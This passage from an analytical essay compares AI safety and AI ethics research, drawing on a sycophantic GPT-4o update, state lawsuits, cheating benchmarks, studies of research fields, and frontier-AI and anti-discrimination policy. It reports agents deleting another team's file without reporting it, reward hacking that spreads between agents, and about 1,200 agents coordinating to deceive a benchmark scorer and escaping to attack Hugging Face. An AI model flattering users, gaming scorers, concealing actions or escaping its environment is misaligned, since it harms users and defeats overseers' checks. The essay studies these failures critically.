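Omar and colleagues did not examine what caused the models' behavior, but OpenAI has described the causes of one failure in a public product. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and three days later it began to withdraw the update. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the model had become sycophantic, meaning that it aimed to please people. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

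The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' feedback sometimes favors agreeable answers, so it probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

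A small change in weights can be enough. Suppose a flattering answer scores 2 points lower than an honest one on the primary signal and 5 points higher on users' thumbs. If the thumbs count for 20% of the reward, flattery loses:

$$0.8 \times (-2) + 0.2 \times 5 = -0.6.$$

If they count for 40%, it wins by 0.8 points, and training starts to push the other way. OpenAI hasn't published the real weights.

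Before the release, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between answers and how much they used it. The users liked it, but this was weak evidence because the test relied partly on the same kind of feedback used in training. If people reward flattery with a thumbs-up, a flattering model will do well in both training and the test. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. Some of its expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway because of the good results with users.

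The episode resembles what Williams and colleagues found with simulated users, and it is good evidence that feedback from real users can push a deployed model toward an exploit. But it wasn't a controlled experiment. Several things changed at once, and users' memory settings may have played a part. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and gave no figures on who received the worst advice.

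### What eight states allege

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that they filed separately in their own state courts but coordinated the suits and share lawyers, and that large passages of the complaints are identical. The eight complaints are therefore not independent investigations.

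The states mainly allege that OpenAI told the public its products were safe when they were not. They say ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and promoted, assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent. Iowa alleges in its suit that the chatbot pretends to be compassionate while preying on the vulnerable (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

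These are allegations that a court would have to establish. The states cite sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI was working to manipulate users and make them dependent. OpenAI partly confirmed this in its 2025 account, admitting that one update was sycophantic, that users' feedback probably contributed, and that it released the model despite some testers' doubts. But it called the behavior unintended and didn't connect the update to anyone's injury. Florida had filed a similar suit in June. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* reports that the complaint cites an analysis of 47,000 conversations in which ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". That ratio alone can't establish sycophancy, because "yes" may have been the right answer to many of the questions.

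OpenAI answered that it has built protections for children and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry. It added that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and that nearly nine in ten of those who use it do so for learning, information or productivity. These figures don't address the states' complaint, which is about the worst cases. If 2% of teenagers spent five hours a day with the chatbot and the rest spent nine minutes, the average would still be just under 15 minutes.

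The suits combine the two reasons for attending to worst cases, optimization pressure and structural disadvantage. The states allege that OpenAI optimized for engagement and that this harmed children and other vulnerable people. These people are vulnerable mostly because of their age or mental state, not because of the institutional history on which the structural argument usually depends.

### Agents that cheat

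In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan began publishing its own tests of AI models. One benchmark in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents, meaning models that carry out tasks with software tools, cheat on ordinary work. It scores each of 20 models by its average cheating rate across 25 scenarios. In one scenario, an agent has to free up space on a shared disk. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

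| Model | Average cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance, although the order of the best few models is less certain. The uncertainty range for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The models faced the same scenarios, so the spread shows that developers can build capable agents that rarely cheat on tasks of this kind. Larger models cheated more in Beigi and colleagues' experiment, but here one of the most capable public models cheated least, so cheating doesn't have to increase with capability.

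The cause of the spread is unclear because Gray Swan compared finished models. Some developers may have used better rewards, trained specifically against cheating or applied less pressure. A test of the optimization argument would have to vary one of these and hold the rest fixed.

A customer may see a higher or lower rate of cheating than 0.8%, because Gray Swan chose scenarios in which cheating was possible, and the customer's tasks may give a model more or less reason to cheat. The score is also an average, so a model that cheated in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 0.8%, and a customer might use the model only for tasks like that one. Every run with cheating counts the same, whether the agent wasted an hour or destroyed another team's work. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them. It pays for the public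 tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

Other tests of recent models are less reassuring. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, July 2026) reported that all five leading models cheated when Britain's AI Security Institute tested them on cybersecurity tasks. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that an earlier version of Gray Swan's best performer attacked forbidden targets more often than two previous OpenAI models. The institute had switched off the filters that normally block such attacks. The tasks and exact models differ, so these results don't contradict the 0.8%, but a low score on one kind of misbehavior is weak evidence about another.

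An agent's teammates can matter even more. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat, and 94% cheated if the teammate's cheat had been accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Testing agents one at a time could therefore give a low cheating rate for a model that cheats mostly in teams.

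In July 2026, a large group of agents did serious harm outside the test they were taking. Faisal reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents were working on a cybersecurity benchmark and should have been isolated from each other. Instead, they exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's automatic scorer. Agents also escaped their closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This incident resembles the Arbital story much more than the hospital case does, because agents pursuing a score found a method that nobody had meant to allow. One incident isn't enough to estimate how often this happens, and these agents were taking a test designed to bring out hacking skills, not serving a customer.

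### Failures outside the record

Audits and incident reports count the failures that somebody looked for or noticed. If failure $f$ happens $n_f$ times and each occurrence has a chance $q_f$ of reaching the record, the expected count is

$$O_f = n_f\,q_f.$$

Suppose AI agents wrongly delete files 500 times, and 60% of the owners complain in public. Suppose also that chatbots wrongly tell 10,000 people that they can't claim a benefit, and 1% of them find out and report it. The incident record would list 300 deletions and 100 wrong answers, although the wrong answers were twenty times as common.

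Existing collections of incidents can be distorted in this way. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 incidents of misbehaving agents and describes them as "Reports, not verified events." Its sources include GitHub, where programmers report software faults, and technical discussion sites. Programmers notice when an agent ruins their code and know where to post about it, whereas a benefits claimant who gets a wrong answer is unlikely to notice the error or know where to report it. The collection is useful for learning what kinds of failure occur, but its percentages partly reflect who writes on those sites.

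Formal audits also miss some people and harms. Everyone in the data that Obermeyer and colleagues studied had insurance and a primary care doctor, so the audit couldn't include people shut out of the health system altogether. It compared Black and White patients because of the social and historical importance of that difference, and its categories didn't allow it to study people with several racial or ethnic identities. Gray Swan's cheating score records whether an agent cheated, but not who was harmed. OpenAI had tests for many kinds of harm in April 2025, but none of its release checks covered the failure that occurred.

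Testers can miss a behavior even when they are looking for it. Efroni (2026) points out in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that human reviewers and AI judges both miss cheating. Efroni's method plants known loopholes in programming tasks so that software can detect when an agent uses one. This gives a reliable count of how often agents use the planted loopholes, but it doesn't cover loopholes that nobody planted.

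Selection can also exaggerate a problem. Auditors tend to examine systems they already suspect, and a large disparity is easier to publish than a small one. If nine out of ten published audits found a disparity, it wouldn't follow that nine out of ten systems have one. Auditors would have to choose systems at random to estimate the share that do, and developers would have to give them access.

Auditors could estimate how many failures they have missed by using a method ecologists use to estimate how many animals they haven't seen. Suppose one team finds 40 distinct failures in a chatbot, a second team finds 30, and 12 appear on both lists. The second team found 30% of the first team's failures. If it also found 30% of all failures, there are about 100 in total, and the teams have missed about 42. The method assumes that the teams search independently and that every failure is equally easy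 to find. If 24 failures appeared on both lists, the estimated total would fall to 50, with only 4 missed. But the larger overlap might only mean that both teams looked in the same places. Two teams that test a chatbot only in standard English could find mostly the same failures and miss all those that occur only in other dialects.

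## What researchers study and what institutions act on

Research fields, like test teams, can miss failures. If safety researchers rarely test in African American English and fairness researchers rarely search as hard as an attacker would, both will miss some of the same failures. Three studies of published research show what each field examines. Company policies and laws matter too, because researchers can document a failure thoroughly without anyone having to act on it.

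### Ten conferences over six years

Silva and Oduro collected the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Seven of the conferences cover machine learning and language processing, and three cover ethics. A language model sorted the papers into safety, ethics, reliability and everything else, then coded the safety and ethics papers in more detail. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020, or 0.5% of the year's total, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. Ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213, so safety overtook ethics in 2025.

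| Share of papers | Safety (2,182) | Ethics (4,226) |
|---|---|---|
| Mention harm to people or social groups | 11.3% | 77.8% |
| Use automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Study people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Draw on deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audit a system | 0.4% | 4.9% |

Eight safety papers mentioned race, six of them only as an attribute in a dataset, and no safety paper named Black or African-diaspora communities. Of the 4,226 ethics papers, only 77 named them. At that rate, about 40 safety papers would have named them, and the difference is too large to be due to chance.

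The study also found little work on the dangers that safety researchers talk about most in public. Only 28 safety papers were mainly about scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities, biological risk or controlling untrustworthy models. Nearly three quarters of the safety papers were about interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red teaming or alignment training.

### How the definitions shape the counts

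Some of these results follow from the sorting rules. Silva and Oduro told the model to put work on social bias in language models under ethics unless a paper treated it mainly as a safety problem with the most advanced models. A study of reward models that misjudge African American English would therefore normally count as ethics, so papers that name Black communities are less likely to be classed as safety. Silva and Oduro acknowledge this and add a check that doesn't depend on the sorting. Of the 254 papers with a real focus on race, only three described the racial harm in safety terms. More than half of the 254 appeared at the three ethics conferences, which published 2.5% of all the papers.

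The figures for harm to people need even more care. The coding instructions did not count catastrophic risk on its own as harm to people, so an abstract that warns AI could help someone start a pandemic might be coded as not mentioning such harm. Ethics papers were by definition those about harm to people and groups. The gap between 11.3% and 77.8% shows that the fields describe different harms, but it is weak evidence that safety researchers care less about people.

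Coding only abstracts misses work described later in a paper, such as an appendix that tests a filter on several dialects. Limiting the corpus to certain conferences also leaves out preprints, workshops and company reports, where new safety research often appears first, so 28 papers is probably a large undercount of the work on scheming and control.

The model's labeling seems to be a smaller problem for the main result. A second model from another company almost always agreed about which papers named Black communities. A human check of the disagreements found four such papers that the original labels had missed, so the true count is somewhat above 77. The models agreed less well on whether safety or ethics was central enough to a paper to include it, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.46, where 1 is perfect.

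The definition of "safety" makes the largest difference. Silva and Oduro compared their labels with those of Roytburg and Miller, who had sorted many of the same papers using a broader definition. The two studies agreed on 81% of the papers that Roytburg and Miller called ethics, but on only 27% of those they called safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition is broader still and covers any research aimed at reducing harm from AI. Under it, most of the 6,408 papers in the two classes would count as safety research, and about 1.2% of that research would name Black communities, rather than none.

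They think this has practical consequences, because a field's boundaries affect what its members read, which projects get funded and which experts governments consult. Even their definition leaves out some of the fairness literature, because research on who may legitimately hold power, or on what a company owes people it has already harmed, doesn't always aim to prevent harm.

### Two readings of the same counts

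Silva and Oduro interpret their results using the work of Sylvia Wynter, a scholar of Black studies, who argues that modern Western thought treats one kind of person, the white bourgeois man, as if he were humanity as a whole. On this reading, safety researchers protect that man and call a disaster a catastrophe only if it would reach him. Silva and Oduro conclude that the field doesn't use severity to separate catastrophe from bias.

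The counts are consistent with this but can't establish it. Nobody in the study rated the severity of any harm, so the study can't rule out that severity explains where the line falls. The 28 papers also fit this reading poorly, because a field that cared mainly about catastrophes for the elite would presumably publish more research on catastrophes.

An alignment researcher would probably reply that most of this work is general. A method that stops a model from cheating protects whoever uses the model, so a paper about it needn't name them, just as a paper about seat belts needn't name the passengers. She might add that specialization is normal and that other people already study discrimination.

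This is a reasonable defense of interpretability research, but safety methods can protect some people less well than others. Silva and Oduro found papers showing that toxicity filters, hate speech classifiers and alignment training can harm racialized users, especially speakers of African American English. The papers framed this harm as an ethics problem, even though these are safety methods. Of the 91 safety papers that evaluated harm and trustworthiness, a category that explicitly includes biased outputs, none made race a substantial topic. Until someone tests a safety method on the groups it might serve badly, we are only assuming that it protects everyone.

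### Papers that pass each other by

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, by Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, examines whether the fields respond to each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected 3,555 papers, about half from each field, including preprints from safety researchers and laboratories. They used a language model to score how directly each paper engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' ideas. They found that 95.4% of the papers scored low on both measures, which they classed as disengaged.

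A quarter of the ethics papers and 40% of the safety papers mentioned the other field, usually in passing, so 95.4% is not the share that never mentioned it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but a low score doesn't show whether the omission was deliberate. A paper on sparse neural networks may leave out ethics because it isn't relevant to the topic. It is also hard to know whether 95.4% is unusual without a comparison, such as how often papers in other neighboring fields engage with each other.

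The scores are also uncertain. When the two researchers first checked a sample, they agreed only moderately. Where scores differed, they read the model's explanation and changed their own judgment if they found it convincing. Their final agreement was substantial but not independent of the model.

Few papers engaged with the other field, and the two fields did so differently. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to reject the other field's framing (1.48% against 0.34%), for example by arguing that fear of future extinction obscures present harm. Safety papers were somewhat more likely to build on both fields (2.14% against 1.19%). The overlap between the fields was mostly about whose values an AI system should follow. None of the 59 papers that built on both fields addressed robustness and resistance to attack, compared with about 20% of the papers that did not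 engage with the other field. Robustness is central to the argument from optimization pressure, so researchers who combine the fields have mostly not studied the problems where a strong search matters.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend studying how safeguards from the two fields interfere with each other and who is harmed when they do. For example, some toxicity filters treat a dialect unfairly, and researchers have proved that learning that is both private and robust to attack can be harder than learning with only one of those properties.

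### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller studied collaboration instead of content, using 6,442 papers from twelve conferences. Among researchers with at least two papers, 83.1% of co-authorship links joined people in the same category. A randomly chosen safety author and ethics author had a 16.9% chance of being linked through five or fewer collaborations, compared with 21.5% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels. So the fields are further apart than they would be by chance, though the difference is modest.

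Their most striking claim is that contact between the fields depends on very few people. The best-connected 5% of authors lay on 88.1% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics, but the figure was still 86.4% when the labels were shuffled. Most of this concentration therefore comes from how scientists collaborate in general, with a few prolific people linking everybody else.

The labels may also make the fields look more separate than they are. The study assigned authors to fields by keywords, and 51% of those with two or more papers had used keywords from both lists. Many of them may have used the other field's terms without doing its research, but the overlap still makes it harder to treat the fields as two closed groups.

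### Distraction and scope

Roytburg and Miller describe the criticisms that the AI safety and AI ethics camps make of each other. Critics of safety research say that attention to unlikely future disasters diverts money and talent from people whom AI already harms, who must then wait for justice until the speculative risks are gone. Critics of ethics research say that its scope is too wide and that an engineer can't easily turn a demand for justice or inclusion into a change to a training run.

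Publication counts offer little support for the argument that safety research draws resources away from ethics research. Between 2020 and 2025, the ethics share of all papers rose from 4.6% to 6.0%, even as safety grew much faster. But paper counts are a poor measure of money or political attention, and ethics research might have grown more if safety research hadn't grown. Decisions by governments and companies would be better evidence of whether safety distracts from ethics.

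The scope argument holds for some recommendations, but the hospital audit produced a specific one, which was to train the software to predict illness instead of cost. Alignment researchers also have trouble making their goals precise, because "what people actually want" is no easier to specify in a training run than "justice".

### Why company policies use capability thresholds

Many AI developers publish a policy on how they will handle severe risks from their most advanced models. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research group that evaluates such models, lists twelve of these policies. METR found that nine of them, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, set capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a company promises to take some action. For instance, if a model could help a novice make a biological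 weapon, the company might have to add safeguards before releasing it.

A capability threshold suits dangers that depend on somebody searching for them. A company can't predict what every criminal will ask, but it can test before release whether a model is able to help. If the model isn't able to, rewording the request won't change that. The threshold therefore covers the worst input without anyone having to find it, provided the testers draw out everything the model can do.

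Discrimination doesn't work this way, because even a system with very limited abilities can discriminate. The hospital software, for example, only predicted bills. A trigger for discrimination would have to depend on results, such as one group being wrongly refused at more than twice the average rate, and someone would have to choose the groups, the use and the limit. A company that sells a general model may not know its uses in advance, but it could still test common ones such as sorting résumés.

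OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) shows how a policy can exclude such failures by design. It tracks AI capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and self-improvement. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a danger qualifies only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. The hospital software's bias was plausible, measurable, and arguably severe. But it wasn't novel, since it didn't depend on advanced technology, and it was neither immediate nor irreversible, since it built up through many decisions that the hospital could have changed.

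In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on new legal requirements and confirmed that the Preparedness Framework was still its foundation for managing the most serious risks. The framework leaves out discrimination. The company also tests its models for social bias, but a bad result on those tests doesn't trigger the framework's safeguards.

The reasoning behind these policies overlaps with the argument from optimization pressure, since misuse and loss of control both involve something searching for a way to do harm. But the criteria in OpenAI's policy rest mainly on how severe the harm would be and how hard it would be to undo. Those are good reasons to act early, and they would apply even to accidents that nothing was searching for.

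### NVIDIA and Cohere

Silva and Oduro name two exceptions among the company policies. The first is the chipmaker NVIDIA's policy, which *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) describes. The policy lists "at-scale discrimination" as one of four main hazards of frontier models, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and manipulation. It doesn't quite match Silva and Oduro's account, in which such discrimination leads to mandatory review by an independent ethics committee.

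NVIDIA scores each model from 1 to 5 on its intended use, its capabilities and how independently it acts, and the highest score becomes its risk category. Category 5 requires approval by an independent committee, and every frontier model belongs there because its possible uses are undefined. Frontier models therefore get this review even if they treat all groups equally, and unequal treatment doesn't automatically trigger it for weaker models. Software like the hospital's would probably be in category 3 because it is used in health care. Its engineers would have to document their tests and safeguards, and someone would review these periodically.

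The policy also includes a formula for scoring particular hazards:

$$\text{risk} = \text{frequency} \times (\text{duration} + \text{speed of onset}) \times (\text{detectability} + \text{predictability}).$$

Scores go up to 64, and a higher score means more risk, so a fault that is harder to detect scores higher. Two invented hazards show how the scoring handles slow harm.

| | Résumé tool marks down one group | Agent wipes a company's files |
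|---|---|---|
| Frequency | High: 4 | Low: 2 |
| Duration | Permanent: 2 | Permanent: 2 |
| Speed of onset | Gradual: 0.5 | Instantaneous: 2 |
| Detectability | Hard to detect: 1 | Easily detectable: 0.5 |
| Predictability | Localized: 0.5 | Random: 2 |
| Risk score | 15 | 20 |

The résumé tool scores lower although its errors are more common and harder to notice. If the assessor classified the tool's errors as random instead of localized, the score would double to 30. The formula has no term for how many people a hazard hurts or how badly off they already are. It comes closest to the structural argument in giving hidden faults a higher score, which fits the concern about failures that nobody counts.

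Cohere (2025), which sells language models to businesses, gives discrimination more prominence. In its policy's example of a model that summarizes résumés for hiring managers, Cohere rates both the likelihood and the severity of a discriminatory outcome as high. It rates the likelihood of malicious uses, such as writing malware, as low among its business customers. It also recognizes that a model could harm a group by refusing to help, for instance if it more often declined to summarize résumés that weren't in English.

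Cohere considers research on catastrophic dangers too immature to build its policy around catastrophic thresholds, so it concentrates on risks that people can observe and measure today. This is an argument from base rates, and the evidence is the large body of research on discrimination. The policy also mentions customers' legal duties and harm to whole groups, but it doesn't argue that a group's history makes an error worse.

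Its release rule is weaker than its ranking of harms. A new model is acceptable if tests show no significant decline from the previous one. Suppose the old model misread 2% of most résumés and 9% of those from one group, and the new model misreads 1% and 9%. The new model passes, although the group's error rate is now nine times the rate for most résumés, up from 4.5 times. Declines too small to be significant could also add up over successive releases.

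### Britain's change of remit

The British government founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 to evaluate, among other things, AI's effects on society. In February 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would study the most serious risks, such as the use of AI for weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and a new team would work with the Home Office on criminal misuse. The institute's 2026 tests of agents that cheat or attack forbidden targets fit this narrower focus.

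The government gave severity and national security as its reasons. Most of the dangers it listed involve criminals or hostile states looking for ways to misuse a model, so they fit the idea of a search, although people do the searching, not a training algorithm. The government did not argue in the announcement that bias does less harm.

Britain's Equality Act still prohibits indirect discrimination, in which a rule that applies to everyone puts a protected group at an unjustified disadvantage. In the same year, the Home Office published the tests showing much higher false positive rates for Black women in police face searches. But the government's specialists in advanced models no longer focus on bias. This change is better evidence of distraction than the publication counts, though it concerns one institute and doesn't show where the money would otherwise have gone.

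### Europe's code for general-purpose models

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk. A code of practice, published in July 2025, gives them a voluntary way to show that they comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter must always assess four risks: weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. An early draft also included large-scale discrimination in its main list.

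The final code moved discrimination to a broader step, in which companies consider risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society, and decide which are systemic. Non-discrimination is among the examples. A company that identifies discrimination as a systemic risk has to analyze it and set its own standard for what is acceptable, but the code doesn't require every company to reach that conclusion. METR (2025) wrote a sample policy for companies that want to follow the code. The policy includes fundamental rights, but its short list of examples to review includes freedom of expression and concentration of power and doesn't mention discrimination.

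This is partly because the Act defines systemic risk as danger that can spread widely and is specific to the most capable models. Discrimination can spread widely, but weaker models cause it too. The Act mostly handles it through separate rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, credit and public benefits, where developers must check their data for bias. The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them were due a year later. The rules for high-risk uses were due in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

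These rules protect rights that everyone has, so they would also cover a left-handed applicant if handedness were a protected trait. They come closer to the structural argument than the capability thresholds do, since lawmakers chose protected traits largely because of past mistreatment. But they don't give an error more weight when its victim is worse off.

### Disparate impact in the United States

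American law recognizes two main kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a trait such as race. Disparate impact means using a rule that looks neutral but harms one group more without sufficient justification. The hospital software didn't use race, so a complaint about it would naturally allege disparate impact.

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible" and directs federal agencies to give such cases low priority. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its civil rights rules for organizations it funds, including many police departments. The Supreme Court had ruled in 2001 that private citizens can't sue under those rules, so only the government could enforce them.

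An executive order can't repeal a statute, and Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, so a rejected applicant can still sue an employer over screening software. But she has to find out that the software disadvantages her group and pay for the case, and the people with the most to lose may be the least able to do either.

The order's stated reason is that disparate-impact rules push employers to consider race to avoid lawsuits, when they should treat people as individuals and reward merit. This is what Green calls formal fairness. It directly contradicts the structural argument, because if a neutral rule is fair whatever its results, an unequal result is no reason to look harder at a failure. The order's concern about racial balancing is serious, but it doesn't apply to the hospital case, where a better target would have helped more Black patients without using anyone's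 race.

California regulates the two kinds of failure separately. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's background paper *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025) treats cutting-edge general models and simple tools that make predictions from historical data as different technologies that fail in different ways. The state's frontier AI law, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, concerns catastrophes that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Employment rules in force since October 2025 cover discrimination by automated systems.

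The "single incident" condition excludes harm that builds up over many incidents. If a model's wrong answers cost 300,000 benefit claimants $5,000 each, the total would be $1.5 billion, but the losses would come from 300,000 separate conversations. Frontier models and hiring tools are also becoming harder to separate, since employers can now use a frontier model to screen applicants. The employment rules would cover discrimination by that model, but its developer wouldn't have to mention it in its plan for catastrophic risk.
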